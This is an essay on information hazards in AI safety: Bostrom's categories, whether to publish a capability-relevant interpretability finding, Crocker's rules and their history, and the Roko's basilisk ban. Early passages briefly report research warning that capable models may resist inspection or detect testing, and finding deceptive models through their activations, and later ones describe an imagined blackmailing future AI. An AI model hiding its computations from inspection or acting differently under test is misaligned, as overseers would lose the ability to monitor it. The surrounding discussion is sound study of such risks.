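# Crocker's rules and the norm of not penalising disclosure of dangerous ideas in AI safety

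## How an idea about AI can be dangerous to share

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Its researchers work largely in public, and some of their findings could also help someone build a more powerful system sooner. Two informal norms affect how people in the field discuss such findings. One is Crocker's rules, which a person declares to invite others to put information before politeness when addressing them. The other is the non-penalisation norm, a promise some individuals make that anyone who brings them a possibly dangerous idea, or a question about one, will not end up worse off for it.

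In the 1990s and 2000s, much of the discussion of AI safety took place on public mailing lists such as the Extropians list and SL4. It later moved to LessWrong, a forum and group blog that opened in 2009, and to the Alignment Forum, a companion site where only members can post. Researchers post papers on arXiv, a free repository that puts manuscripts online before peer review. Anyone can read all of these without an account.

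LessWrong's readers include people who build AI for a living, and some of them also write there. The site's wiki page *Information Hazards*, which collects posts on dangerous knowledge, lists one from July 2022 on the internal secrecy policy of Conjecture, an AI company in London. Corporate research teams also have a strong influence on mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations inside a trained model produce its behaviour, according to the 2025 survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A post meant for fellow safety researchers therefore also reaches people whose job is to make models more capable.

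A dangerous idea may also reach AI models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that if methods for inspecting AI systems are online, sufficiently capable models may learn to arrange their computations in ways that resist inspection. The paper presents this as a possibility, by analogy with models that notice when someone is testing them.

### Harm from true information

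The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject most of its vocabulary. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition leaves out lies and errors, though they do harm too. Bostrom sorted the hazards by the form in which the information travels. Three of those forms matter here, and a burglar, Bostrom's own example of someone whom information makes more dangerous, can illustrate all three.

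A data hazard is specific information that could be used to cause harm. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon; for a burglar, it would be the alarm code. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without such details, because someone with the ability can work them out. For example, a burglar who had never thought to look for a spare key could find one after hearing that people hide them near the front door. Bostrom adds that just showing something is possible can make others more likely to succeed in copying it, and he gives the nuclear bomb as an example.

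An attention hazard is the risk that someone creates by pointing out that already available information matters. Suppose a village newsletter prints the names of families away on holiday, and the local burglar has never read it. A neighbour who warns people in the pub that a burglar could use the newsletter may give him the idea. Bostrom takes this risk seriously because anyone who wants to do harm has to search through a huge number of possible methods, and a warning about an effective one shortens the search. Repeating an idea can therefore still be harmful when the idea is already public.

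Calling an idea an information hazard does not settle whether it should stay secret. Bostrom declined to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. The label also depends on whose harm one counts. Bostrom noted that, from a criminal's point of view, the police learning where he is would be an information hazard. His catalogue also includes the knowing-too-much hazard, in which having certain information can make someone a target or an object of dislike. A person who is punished for sharing a dangerous idea suffers this kind of harm.

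On LessWrong, people shortened "information hazard" to "infohazard", and for some of them it came to suggest knowledge that hurts whoever learns it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded the site, argued in *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info* (2022) that the word was being used for two different kinds of information. A spoiler hurts the person who hears it, and a reader halfway through a novel might pay a penny to avoid one. Knowing a cheap way to make nuclear weapons out of household materials would do the average person no direct harm and might even profit them, but society would much rather nobody knew it than everybody did. For this second kind, he first favoured "sociohazard", then liked a reader's suggestion of "outfohazard", and then found that his mind kept turning that into "exfohazard".

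An exfohazard is information that does no harm to the individual who knows it but becomes dangerous if widely known. One commenter under the post had never seen the word and preferred to leave Bostrom's broader term to people in fields such as biodefence who already used it. *Can knowledge hurt you* (2025), a popular explainer, has since used "exfohazard" for knowledge that endangers a society rather than a person. The word is useful because it makes clear that the danger depends on how many people know. In practice, this means nobody can recognise an exfohazard by how it feels to know it.

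### When a safety finding is also a capability insight

Suppose a researcher working alone on interpretability has been changing how small language models learn, hoping to make their internal workings easier to understand. One change succeeds, and to her surprise it also lets the models reach the same test scores with about a fifth of the usual training computation. She has tried it only on small models. She wants to post it on LessWrong so that colleagues can use it to study models they don't yet understand.

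If the saving is real, she has a capability insight, an idea that would make AI systems more powerful or cheaper to build, whatever its use for safety. With a fivefold saving, a leading company could keep its budget and train as though it had five times the compute, while a group with a fifth of that budget could train what only the leading company can train today. Even if neither intends harm, this could worry someone who thinks AI is already advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. Her finding is an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms, because a competent engineer could reproduce it from a paragraph of explanation, without her code. It is also an exfohazard, because knowing it does not harm her. Even if the trick had already appeared unnoticed in an old paper, posting it would create an attention hazard.

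Someone who knows what the parts of a network do can use that knowledge to watch the network or to improve it, so her double result is less of a coincidence than it looks. Barez and colleagues describe models with deceptive behaviour that standard tests do not reveal, but that other researchers detected from the models' activations, the numbers that pass through a network as it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists ways to improve models. Engineers could make a model faster by skipping the parts of a computation that do not change the answer. They could also trace how particular training examples influence its predictions and then choose better data, using the same tool that traces dishonest answers to the data behind them. Finally, they could find the components that a given task relies on and devise more efficient training methods around them.

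*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) proposes what the British and American AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models, should share with their counterparts abroad. It places early safety research in a "gray area". Sharing this research could prevent duplicated work and build trust, but it could also leak capability research if nobody reviews it carefully first.

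One well-documented and much-discussed case comes from interpretability research. In December 2022, a paper known as H3, short for "hungry hungry hippos", proposed a language-model design that needs less compute to process long texts. The usual design, the transformer, uses a mechanism called attention to compare every piece of a text with every other, so its compute grows with the square of the text's length, n². H3's compute grows in proportion to n log n. Going from 1,000 pieces of text to 8,000 multiplies n² by 64 but n log n by only about ten. As the LessWrong post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* recounts, the H3 paper and a follow-up called Hyena both credited part of their inspiration to an interpretability study by the AI company Anthropic.

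*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* gives the two papers a small chance of bringing advanced AI much closer, though its author came to take the downsides of publication more seriously. One commenter was more doubtful. Other papers had credited interpretability research for improvements, but the commenter knew of none that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model, and argued that extra structure built into a network rarely keeps its advantage as models grow. The commenter named exceptions, including skip connections and layer normalisation, which are now standard in large models, and granted that a single real success could have a very large effect. A paper's acknowledgement of inspiration is also weak evidence of cause, since the researchers might have arrived at the design anyway. H3's family of designs did survive, though, and Barez and colleagues treat Mamba, a later member,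 as a representative alternative to the transformer.

There is also little evidence of safety benefits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges that interpretability has so far yielded few tools that make leading systems safer in practice, and Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer largely untested. The invented researcher must therefore weigh a speculative benefit against a speculative danger. She has measured her saving only on small models, and savings of that kind tend to vanish at scale, but hers could matter a great deal if it persists.

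### What a person with such an idea can do

She has roughly five options.

1. Stay silent, and either drop the work or carry on alone.
2. Ask one person whose judgement she trusts whether the idea is dangerous.
3. Tell a trusted group, such as a research team or a closed circle of safety researchers.
4. Tell an AI company, which might use the idea for safety, for its products or for both.
5. Publish it in a forum post, a paper or a code release.

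Asking one person about an idea or telling a small, chosen group is private disclosure, while publication makes the idea available to anyone. Telling a company starts as private disclosure, but the person sharing the idea has no way to know how many of the company's staff will hear it or what they will do with it.

Disclosing a secret is much easier than making it secret again, as one of the articles summarised in *We summarized the top info hazard articles* points out. The digest is by Nonlinear, an organisation that helps start charitable projects. A researcher who has found a cheaper way to train AI can publish it later if she stays silent now, but she can't make it secret again once she has published it. The digest also mentions the custom in computer security of not publicising a vulnerability until there is a fix. This custom helps her less than it helps a programmer who has found a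 flaw in a web browser, because the browser's maker can repair the flaw before it is publicised, whereas there is no equivalent fix for cheaper training.

Saying nothing can also do harm. The researcher's colleagues lose a method they could have used, and somebody else may find the saving anyway and be less careful with it. Revealing that the idea exists while withholding the details can be worse. Bostrom observed that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. He cited *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, if a researcher tells a forum that she has a result about training costs but cannot discuss it, readers learn which subject to investigate.

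An idea shared only within a closed group can still leak. In the comments under *Publishing alignment research and exfohazards*, a forum post on this problem, one reader doubted that any website or vetting scheme within the community's reach could keep out a determined intelligence service. On that view, a private forum for dangerous ideas would exclude the harmless public but not the most capable outsiders. A training shortcut is more likely to leak through a member who changes jobs or mentions the idea to a friend at a company.

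A researcher can also choose how much to disclose. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposed four levels of openness for research artefacts. At the first, the researcher publishes everything the law permits. At the second, she redacts whatever bears on capability and records why. The third is controlled access, in which vetted outsiders can see the sensitive material under agreed terms. The fourth is delayed release, in which she announces immediately that the work exists and why it is on hold, then releases it when the risk has fallen.

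The ladder suits a dataset of attack prompts better than her finding. She could redact the compute saving and publish only the gain in readability, but both come from the same alteration, and anyone who tried it would notice how quickly the training finished. Delayed release has a similar weakness. Navaie holds that announcing a restriction and its basic rationale leaves the restriction intact. That is plainly true for a list of passwords but doubtful for an idea hazard, given Bostrom's point that knowing something is possible can be a good part of the secret.

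Navaie would give the decision to a review committee rather than to her alone. The committee would include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no ties to the study and an outside expert in the subject. They would record who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how bad the harm would be, what could reduce it, which level of the ladder applies and when to review the decision. They would also sign a public log entry. An independent researcher currently has no such committee. If she had one, she would still have to explain the idea to at least two other people to get their advice on whether to share it, and trust them not to hold it against her.

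## What Crocker's rules ask, and of whom

Crocker's rules are named after Lee Daniel Crocker, a programmer who posted to the Extropians list in the 1990s. One of the earliest explanations of them is a message Yudkowsky sent to the list on 28 September 1999, *Crocker's Rules (WAS: Women, fire...)*, describing how he had always understood them. Other people could say whatever they liked to him, and "if I take offense, it's my fault". He did not claim a right to say whatever he liked to others and blame them for minding. He wrote that he wasn't being altruistic and expected nothing in return. He wanted people to be able to reach him in as little time as possible and to tell him unpleasant truths. He ended by declaring that he was operating under the rules.

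The word "always" suggests that the name was already in use, but it is unclear what Crocker had written earlier, or where. He joined the discussion within two hours. Hal Finney, a cryptographer on the list, had just recommended a maxim from the design of computer protocols: be conservative in what you send and liberal in what you accept. Applied to people, it means trying not to give offence and trying not to take it. Crocker replied that he did this in practice, but that some listeners were so fragile that they stifled communication altogether. Finney had also written that politeness exists for a reason, and Crocker agreed that it, like pain, had evolved for good reasons.

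That afternoon Crocker put tolerance on a scale from 1 to 10. People at 1 think a speaker must apologise to every listener for every slight, and people at 10 think speakers may be as inflammatory as they like and listeners must put up with it. He placed himself at 8 or 9 and society at 4 or 5. He thought listeners in general had an obligation to tolerate speech they disliked, whereas Yudkowsky asked this only of people who had volunteered. Yudkowsky's version lasted, so he may have shaped the rules more than their name suggests.

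Crocker's rules predate Wikipedia, which opened in January 2001, more than a year after Yudkowsky's message. The LessWrong wiki entry *Crocker's Rules* credits Crocker with framing the rules and introduces him as an early contributor to Wikipedia who helped to write its policies, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the rules grew out of arguments between Wikipedia editors.

The wording that most people quote comes from a two-paragraph page that Yudkowsky later wrote for the website of SL4, the other early mailing list. *Crock, Crocker, Crockiest*, a LessWrong post with instructions for a meetup, has the organiser read the page aloud to everyone before they start.

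### What the declaration covers

Suppose the researcher with the cheaper training method shows a colleague a draft of her write-up and declares Crocker's rules. He may now write "your main result rests on two tiny models, and I couldn't follow section three" without first finding something to praise. In the SL4 page's terms, he may optimise his message for information instead of for being nice to her. Her declaration permits him to be blunt but doesn't require it.

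She also takes responsibility for how she reacts, so if the comment about section three upsets her, she can't blame him. According to the SL4 page, anyone may even call the declarer a moron and claim to be doing her a favour.

Someone who declares Crocker's rules gains no right to be rude in return. Several people on the Extropians list misread this in 1999, and Yudkowsky told Finney, with some impatience, that the rules were about what you read, not what you write. He compared a declaration to a sticker on a computer protocol saying that no incoming message could crash it, which would not permit the protocol to send out noise. He added that a person could follow the rules without telling anyone, by not getting angry when called an arrogant bastard. But that person would miss most of the benefit, since others would not know they could be direct.

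Someone who declares Crocker's rules gets no promise that her colleague will accept the same treatment. One mailing list member had concluded that the rules only worked if both parties agreed to them, and Yudkowsky emphatically disagreed. He said anyone could be rude to him, whether or not they followed the rules themselves, though he thought two people who both followed them would exchange ideas faster.

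Finally, she can't impose the rules on anyone else. According to the wiki entry, Crocker repeatedly said people could adopt them only for themselves and could not force them on a forum or use them to exclude anyone. The entry gives no source, but this fits what Yudkowsky wrote to Finney in 1999. He would not want people to adopt the rules under peer pressure, because someone who wasn't ready might permanently damage their chances of learning the discipline.

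Someone who declares Crocker's rules keeps more rights than a reader of the SL4 page might expect. She can disagree with the criticism, and she can stop reading, since Crocker held that listeners had no duty to keep listening. She can also object to messages for reasons other than offence. Yudkowsky pointed out the next day that nobody had to tolerate spam, and that "this doesn't belong on the list" was still a fair complaint.

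Several better-known ideas about frank speech sound similar but place the duty on the speaker. Radical honesty, which the psychotherapist Brad Blanton popularised in the 1990s, asks the speaker to tell everyone the truth, including people who would rather not hear it. Blanton thought this would free the speaker from the strain of lying. Under Crocker's rules, as the wiki entry notes, the researcher should still be tactful with anyone who hasn't accepted the rules. Radical candor, from Kim Scott's 2017 management book of that name, asks a manager to criticise staff plainly while showing that she cares about them. This mainly benefits the employee who hears the criticism.

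Psychological safety also differs from Crocker's rules. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, defined it in 1999 as a belief shared by the members of a team that it is safe to take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake. One member cannot create it by declaring it, because it depends on how everyone expects everyone else to react. It protects whoever speaks up. Crocker's rules also make speaking up easier, but the listener takes on the duty for her own benefit, to get the information.

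### How much politeness to drop

Someone who declares Crocker's rules does not specify how blunt others should be. In the LessWrong thread *Crocker's Rules: How far to take it?*, a person thinking of declaring them asked what had happened to people who tried it. The discussion soon turned to an imaginary writer, Alan, whose essays nobody recommends. His friends know how hard he worked on them and can't bring themselves to mention the clumsy structure. He begs them to be frank and declares Crocker's rules, but they stay polite.

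One commenter sketched four replies that Alan might get to his essay, all of which Crocker's rules permit. The gentlest calls the essay pretty good and suggests improving a sentence. Another apologises for not liking it and points to a metaphor that didn't work. A third calls the essay badly written, explains why, and recommends a complete rewrite. The last calls it the stupidest piece of trash the reader has seen all week and advises Alan to give up writing.

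Another commenter then proposed a politeness scale from +10 to −10. At +10 the speaker is so courteous that Alan mistakes disapproval for approval, at zero the speaker is strictly businesslike, and at −10 the speaker is abusive in order to end the relationship. The gentle reply scores +8 if the speaker secretly thinks the essay is bad, and the apologetic one scores +4. The call for a rewrite scores +2 if it helps Alan see what to fix and −2 if it doesn't, and the last reply scores −9. The commenter guessed that people who declare Crocker's rules hope to move others from about +9 to about +3. People can easily come across as three points ruder than they intend, so a speaker who aims for +3 can make that mistake without falling below zero.

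But people put zero in different places. As a third participant pointed out, a remark at +10 for one listener would be only +2 for a listener whose baseline was 8 points higher, and −7 for one whose baseline was 17 points higher. So Alan's friends cannot find a setting that suits everybody. This is an argument for a declaration, because by making one Alan tells them that he will put up with it if they misjudge the setting. His declaration doesn't oblige them to try. One commenter thought it rude of them to stay at +9 after he had begged, but another saw nothing rude in turning down a demand, provided they told him so honestly.

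### People who never opted in

Alan's essay might be on a public website, where other writers will also read the feedback. This problem came up on LWN, a news site for Linux developers, in the comments under *Too many lords, not enough stewards* (2018). A remark about taking responsibility for one's own feelings had reminded a reader of Crocker's rules. The commenter neilbrown, a retired maintainer of Linux code, liked the rules. He imagined adding a tag to the file that lists who maintains each part of the system. A maintainer with the tag would accept Crocker's rules on the project's mailing lists and promise to be polite to everyone else.

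Another LWN commenter, excors, objected that hundreds of people might read an email to one maintainer. Suppose Alice makes an argument on the list, and Bob calls her a moron. Alice has accepted Crocker's rules and shrugs it off. Eve hasn't accepted them, and because she silently agreed with Alice, she feels the insult applies to her too. She decides not to join in, and may be nervous of Bob even in unrelated discussions. Over time, only the newcomers who enjoy this sort of exchange stay on the list.

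Another participant, farnz, thought that people acting in bad faith were the greater danger. If nobody challenges a racist remark because its target has declared Crocker's rules, racists learn that they are welcome and other people stay away. In neilbrown's view, someone who had declared the rules could still tell the sender that the message was harmful, warn the rest of the list, or stop reading the sender's emails. He admitted that the rules were "only half a solution", because they help people to speak without fear of a misunderstanding but don't tell them what is worth saying.

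That answers farnz better than it answers excors. Alice may well be able to speak up about a slur, but Eve will be put off by ordinary bluntness, and Alice can't consent to it on Eve's behalf. Farnz suggested that somebody restate Bob's remark as the technical question he presumably meant, then answer that. Alice would get her answer, and Eve would see that people on the list don't accept the insult. It would be simpler still for Alice to ask for blunt comments in private, because then they could only upset her, and she has agreed to receive them.

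Newcomers may also worry that refusing to declare Crocker's rules will make them look thin-skinned if everyone around them has already declared. One participant in the *How far to take it?* thread felt that LessWrong users declared the rules, or behaved as though they applied, so often that the site might as well put them in its banner. A reply objected that the person receiving the criticism must decide whether rudeness is acceptable, and that people who mind harsh criticism should still feel welcome. A banner would take that decision away from them. *Crock, Crocker, Crockiest* warns organisers against forcing anyone to take part, and says that a room full of people being rude to you is much worse than one person doing it.

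### A declarer who is hurt anyway

On LWN, the commenter mjg59 rejected the premise of the rules. He wrote that they suppose a bad reaction to somebody's words is your own fault, and "that's not how people work". Neilbrown said he had no use for the idea of fault. If he accepts somebody's patch and it turns out to contain a bug, he doesn't care whose fault the bug is, but as maintainer he has to make sure somebody fixes it. He saw his feelings as his responsibility in the same way. Mjg59 correctly pointed out that the SL4 page uses the word "fault".

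Neilbrown's reading is still the more useful of the two. Suppose the researcher declares Crocker's rules, then cries when she reads that her experiments are worthless. If the rules required her not to feel hurt, she would have broken them involuntarily. If they require her to deal with the hurt without penalising her colleague for it, she can keep her word by closing her laptop and answering the next day. Yudkowsky did hope for more. He described the rules as a discipline that lets a person hear honest rudeness as communication rather than disrespect, and the SL4 page warns people without that discipline not to declare the rules.

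Finney had doubted in 1999 that most people could manage it. He thought they would try not to take offence, get hurt anyway and hide it, perhaps even from themselves, and that the resentment would come out later. Yudkowsky agreed that most people would fail, and said this was why nobody should assume that other people follow the rules. Hidden resentment is worse for the colleague than an open quarrel. He was blunt because she invited him to be, and he may never find out that she thinks less of him for it.

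In *I declare Crocker's Rules today*, Ben Kuhn thought that one of the big problems with the rules was that people don't believe the declarer's promise not to be angry. As a partial remedy, he put an anonymous form on his blog and invited readers to tell him anything they would normally keep to themselves, such as whether he wore too much cologne or had an annoying voice. If a comment did offend him, he wrote, at least he wouldn't be offended at the person who sent it. This protects the sender even if Kuhn lacks the discipline to keep his promise, but he can't ask critics what they meant unless they leave a name.

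### What happened when people tried it

Kuhn kept his form open briefly, until late on a Wednesday night. He announced it before any replies had come in, and his post gives no results.

*Crock, Crocker, Crockiest* describes a meetup exercise in which participants who want blunt treatment wear a yellow bandana, and those who want others to put being nice ahead of being informative wear a green one. Those willing to coach others add a white one. Anyone can take off a bandana at any time, and everyone tries to talk to both yellow and green wearers. An earlier design put the bluntest conversation at one wall and the nicest at the other, but people would have had to walk to the blunt end to speak to someone there, exposing themselves to bluntness they had not asked for. The organiser who wrote the instructions called the exercise untried. A commenter later asked how it had gone, but no reply appears.

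The *How far to take it?* thread is the closest thing to a collection of results, but it contains little evidence. The person who started it knew of no one who claimed that the rules had ruined their life, and recalled one LessWrong writer's report that the rules had helped people change their minds in conversation. One commenter had found them most useful for criticism of writing style. Another had tried declaring the rules to people outside LessWrong, which only confused them, even after an explanation. A sceptic said that people had been declaring the rules for at least ten years and asked how many useful conversations had happened only because of them, but nobody gave a number.

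One participant said such a number would have to measure how often people keep back something useful that they would have told you if you had declared Crocker's rules. This is a good test, but personal reports can't meet it. Alan can count the blunt comments he receives after declaring, but he doesn't know which of them he would have received anyway, and he never hears the ones that people still keep to themselves.

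### Objections to blunt speech

Many critics argue that politeness carries information. In March 2026 a programmer published *I beg you to follow Crocker's Rules, even if you will be rude to me*, a blog post about messages at work. In one example, a nervous colleague apologises for the long message, says they aren't totally sure, and suggests there might be an issue with the caching layer, the part of a system that keeps copies of data for quick access. The programmer would prefer a message saying that the caching layer adds 400 milliseconds to certain requests, with the evidence attached.

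Readers on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, noticed that the shorter message also left out the colleague's uncertainty. One suggested putting "it looks like" before the claim. Another doubted that this would help, because some people say "looks like" even when reading a number off a digital display. A third said that writing "I know you're the expert on the codebase" reminded him to check whether he had misunderstood something, which could take hours but made his message worth reading.

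These are good objections to the blog post but weaker ones to Crocker's rules, because a person who puts information first will keep hedges that express real doubt and drop the rest. The organiser of the bandana exercise applied the same test to insults. If someone forgets to take his shoes off indoors, you can tell him about the shoes, but calling him a moron as well adds no information.

A harder version of the objection came up in the 1999 discussion, when one list member asked Crocker whether a speaker's view of the audience wasn't part of a message's honest content, and why listeners shouldn't be offended if the speaker shows contempt for them. Crocker conceded that nobody could use language without its social implications, though he wished they could. The wiki entry counts this as an advantage, since knowing that a speaker is losing patience can be useful evidence. But if the researcher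 can learn from her colleague's rudeness what he thinks of her, she would lose information by ignoring it. She can conclude that he is a poor choice of collaborator, and act on that, without being angry with him.

A declaration can also look like trolling, especially if it comes with an attack on manners. In his first message, Yudkowsky hoped that the discipline would drive out a "sick culture" of politeness, and at least one member of the list complained that Crocker had annoyed everyone by disparaging politeness. Crocker replied that Extropians questioned ageing, death and God, and that angry reactions shouldn't stop them from questioning politeness too. His reply defends debating politeness but does little to help someone who just wants frank comments on a draft. Strangers who hear "I follow Crocker's rules" may well expect the speaker to start insulting them, and according to the bandana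 instructions, some people wearing yellow will assume they can insult others.

Dan Fabulich, another member of the list, thought that the rules undermined politeness in a less obvious way. He argued that if they were as good as Yudkowsky claimed, everyone should follow them, so those who didn't must lack discipline, which would make them lazy or stupid. Because it is much harder to be polite to people you think of as inferior, he expected people who adopted the rules to stop being civil to everyone else in practice. Yudkowsky answered that he meant a discipline like mathematics or bridge-building, and that not having learnt it was no more a moral failing than not being an Olympic swimmer. He also listed disciplines that he was still struggling with.

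Yudkowsky was right that the contempt doesn't follow from the rules. But Fabulich's point was partly about psychology, and there Yudkowsky offered little beyond his confidence that anyone fit to declare the rules could suppress a feeling of superiority. That confidence is hard to accept, because Crocker had guessed in the same discussion that the vast majority of offence came from reasonable speakers talking to bad listeners, and a speaker who believes that will seldom conclude that he was at fault.

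### Tone or taboo

*I beg you to follow Crocker's Rules* started an argument about what the rules are for. It describes them as a mutual agreement to skip social padding, in which the declarer tells other people that their worries about how he will react are theirs to manage. One Hacker News reader said this was backwards, since the declarer is supposed to manage his own reactions. Another added that declaring the rules doesn't let you tell other people how to write. The programmer who wrote it admits that he thinks less of colleagues who open with pleasantries. That is a preference about style, and arguably a breach of the rules, because he is penalising people for how they address him.

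One commenter, who claimed to have been there when the rules were invented, objected that the post was about style, when the rules had been about subject matter. He wrote that they were a response to people who treated the mere discussion of certain topics as offensive, and that whoever declared them was promising not to take offence at any topic raised in good faith. Another reader answered that an idea's inventors have no special authority over what it later means, and that speaking plainly about a colleague's code is much the same as speaking plainly about a taboo.

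The messages from 1999 give the commenter some support. The day after his declaration, Yudkowsky wrote that the rules applied to "being offended by subject matter". Crocker complained of people who took offence at the simple honest content of a message. In a quarrel that June, a man had described a disrespectful attitude to women that he thought was common. Others objected, and Crocker told him not to apologise for reporting it. But nobody in that exchange mentioned any rules, so it shows only what concerned Crocker at the time.

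Yudkowsky's own description, however, supports both readings. In the same message about subject matter, he said the main point of the rules was to rule out objections on grounds of political incorrectness, bluntness or personal insult. The first is about taboo and the other two are mostly about tone. The SL4 page leans towards tone, with its complaint that everyone is afraid to tell you you're wrong. Most people who declare the rules today have probably read that page and not the mailing list. The commenter is therefore right that the blog post leaves something out, but wrong to treat style as a distraction from the rules' purpose.

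The difference matters when the researcher with the cheaper training method is the one speaking. If her colleague has promised only to tolerate bluntness, she can skip the pleasantries. If he has also promised not to take offence at any honest question, she can ask whether her method is too dangerous to publish without worrying that he will be angry with her for asking. Neither promise covers what he might do for reasons other than offence, such as warning her employer, or any harm the answer could do to other people.

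## Why accepting blunt speech does not make dangerous content safe

Even if everyone on a forum has declared Crocker's rules, the researcher with the cheaper training method would be mistaken to think she can now post it there. Her readers have promised not to mind what she writes, but that promise does not make the method safe to share.

1. Someone who declares Crocker's rules gives up their own complaint about being offended.
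2. Giving up a complaint binds only the person who gives it up.
3. An exfohazard harms people who have given up nothing.
4. Therefore, a declaration of Crocker's rules does not permit anyone to spread an exfohazard.

Someone who declares Crocker's rules gives up complaints about how people treat her in conversation, such as the flaming, trolling and abuse mentioned in the wiki entry on the rules. If somebody politely posts her home address on the forum, she can still object, because her complaint is that he has put her in danger.

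This is almost enough to settle the matter. Even if everyone declared Crocker's rules, they would have promised not to be offended by the training method, but would not have agreed to accept whatever companies did with it. The other two premises matter to someone who reads a declaration more broadly, as a promise to accept any result of honest speech.

Even on that reading, the forum's members could consent only for themselves. Parents can consent to an operation for a small child because the law gives them that authority, but nobody has authorised the members of a forum to accept risks for the rest of the world. On LWN, Alice could not accept insults on behalf of Eve, even though Eve was reading the same list. Most of the people a dangerous AI could harm will never visit the forum.

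Exceptions to the claim that the harm falls on outsiders are easier to find. If the researcher tells one colleague and the colleague tells nobody, no outsider suffers. But outsiders are safe because the colleague is discreet, not because he is hard to offend. An easily offended colleague who keeps secrets would be a better person to tell than one who has declared Crocker's rules but gossips.

Publishing the method might still do more good than harm, and she is free to argue that it would, but her readers' tolerance for blunt speech is not a reason to publish it.

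### When only the hearer is at risk

Some information, such as a spoiler, harms only the person who hears it. *What are information hazards?* quotes a more serious example from Bostrom, that knowing the day and hour of their death might cast a shadow over some people's lives. If the hearer is the only one at risk, her consent could make it acceptable to tell her. But declaring Crocker's rules does not give that consent, just as a novelist who asks for frank comments on her manuscript has not asked to be told the ending of a thriller she is reading.

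She could give specific consent, but only if she knew roughly what she was agreeing to. This is easy with a spoiler. Yudkowsky noted in *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info* that people on Reddit and Discord hide a book's ending behind spoiler tags to protect readers, not to keep it secret from them. From the tag, she can tell what kind of harm to expect without learning who the murderer is. She also knows whether she would mind, since a spoiler harms only people who want to read the ending, as *Can knowledge hurt you* points out.

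A frightening argument is hard to label. The LessWrong post *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* opens with a warning that it could seriously distress some readers, and suggests that they come back when they can think clearly about it. It adds that reading on while anxious risks bringing about the thing the post describes. This warning helps people who know they are already anxious or distressed. Others can't tell whether the argument will frighten them until they have read it, when it is too late to refuse. A more exact warning would have to explain what is frightening, which would reveal part of the argument.

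### Warning an author bluntly

Crocker's rules are more useful once a dangerous post is public. Suppose the researcher posts her method, and a reader who trains large models sees what it could save. If he doesn't know how she takes criticism, he may spend half an hour writing a message that praises her work and asks whether she has considered its wider implications. She may take this for mild interest and reply hours later. If she has declared Crocker's rules, he can write "take this post down now, and ask me why in private". She gets the message sooner and can't mistake how strongly he feels. The delay matters because taking down the post won't remove the copies that readers have already saved.

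Agreeing to hear the warning does not oblige her to obey it. She may know that the trick has been in textbooks for years, and tell him so just as bluntly.

A writer's declaration of Crocker's rules only works if the reader believes it. In the Hacker News discussion of *I beg you to follow Crocker's Rules*, one commenter guessed that for every person who really wants bluntness, several dozen say they do but end up resenting it, and that some of them retaliate. That is only an impression, but a reader who shares it will probably soften his warning despite the declaration.

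Nor does her declaration bind the reader, who may be furious that she posted the method at all.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known example of such fury on LessWrong dates from July 2010. A user called Roko argued that a powerful and well-meaning future AI might punish people who had known it could exist but had not done all they could to help create it, because the prospect of punishment would make people help. The AI would have most reason to punish those who had thought about this argument, so reading the post would supposedly put someone at risk.

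The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. LessWrong's history of the episode, *Roko's basilisk*, reprints the main texts. Roko meant the argument as a reason not to build this kind of AI. He also mentioned that the idea had given terrible nightmares to one person at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the research organisation Yudkowsky had helped found.

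Yudkowsky quoted the sentence about nightmares and replied in the public comments, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." In capital letters, he told Roko not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because only such thinking could give them a motive to carry out the threat. He said he was banning the post to spare people nightmares and to avoid creating that motive, though he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try thinking in such detail knew enough to succeed. He was disheartened that people could be clever enough to have a dangerous thought but not clever enough to keep quiet about it. He then deleted the post with its comments and banned the subject from the site for several years.

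Some members fought the ban. One of them, waitingforgodel, threatened to raise the risk of human extinction by 0.0001% each time Yudkowsky censored something, by sending emails in favour of a law that would make a safe AI less likely. Seven weeks later, in December 2010, waitingforgodel reported in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* carrying out the threat after Yudkowsky deleted another post. Readers worked out that 0.0001% of the world's population was about 6,790 people and asked whether this was a reasonable response to a deleted blog post. Waitingforgodel was also building a website to show LessWrong posts as they were deleted.

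The comments under that post are the closest thing to a record of how the basilisk affected readers. One member who had never seen it was glad of the ban and resented waitingforgodel for making it more likely that they would come across it by accident. Several who had read it wished they hadn't, and one said it was the only thing they knew that they would rather not know. Others were unharmed, including one who had found it silly and forgotten the details. A latecomer asked what the idea was, then decided not to look after several people advised against it.

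One commenter did not take the argument seriously on first reading, and suffered "severe mental trauma" only after learning that Yudkowsky had censored it. They took the censorship as evidence that the danger might be real. They also blamed much of the trauma on existing anxiety and depression, with isolation as the chief cause. These accounts come from a few volunteers in one heated thread, so they can't show how common any of these reactions was.

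### How the idea spread

A few months after the ban, an anonymous editor added the episode to an article about LessWrong on RationalWiki, a website devoted to debunking pseudoscience. The editor wrongly assumed from Yudkowsky's comments that LessWrong's members believed in the basilisk, though most of those who had replied to Roko had rejected his argument. Because of the ban, members could not explain this on their own site, so RationalWiki was the main source on the subject for several years. Its editors also misread Roko's attack on Yudkowsky's plans for AI as an advertisement for them.

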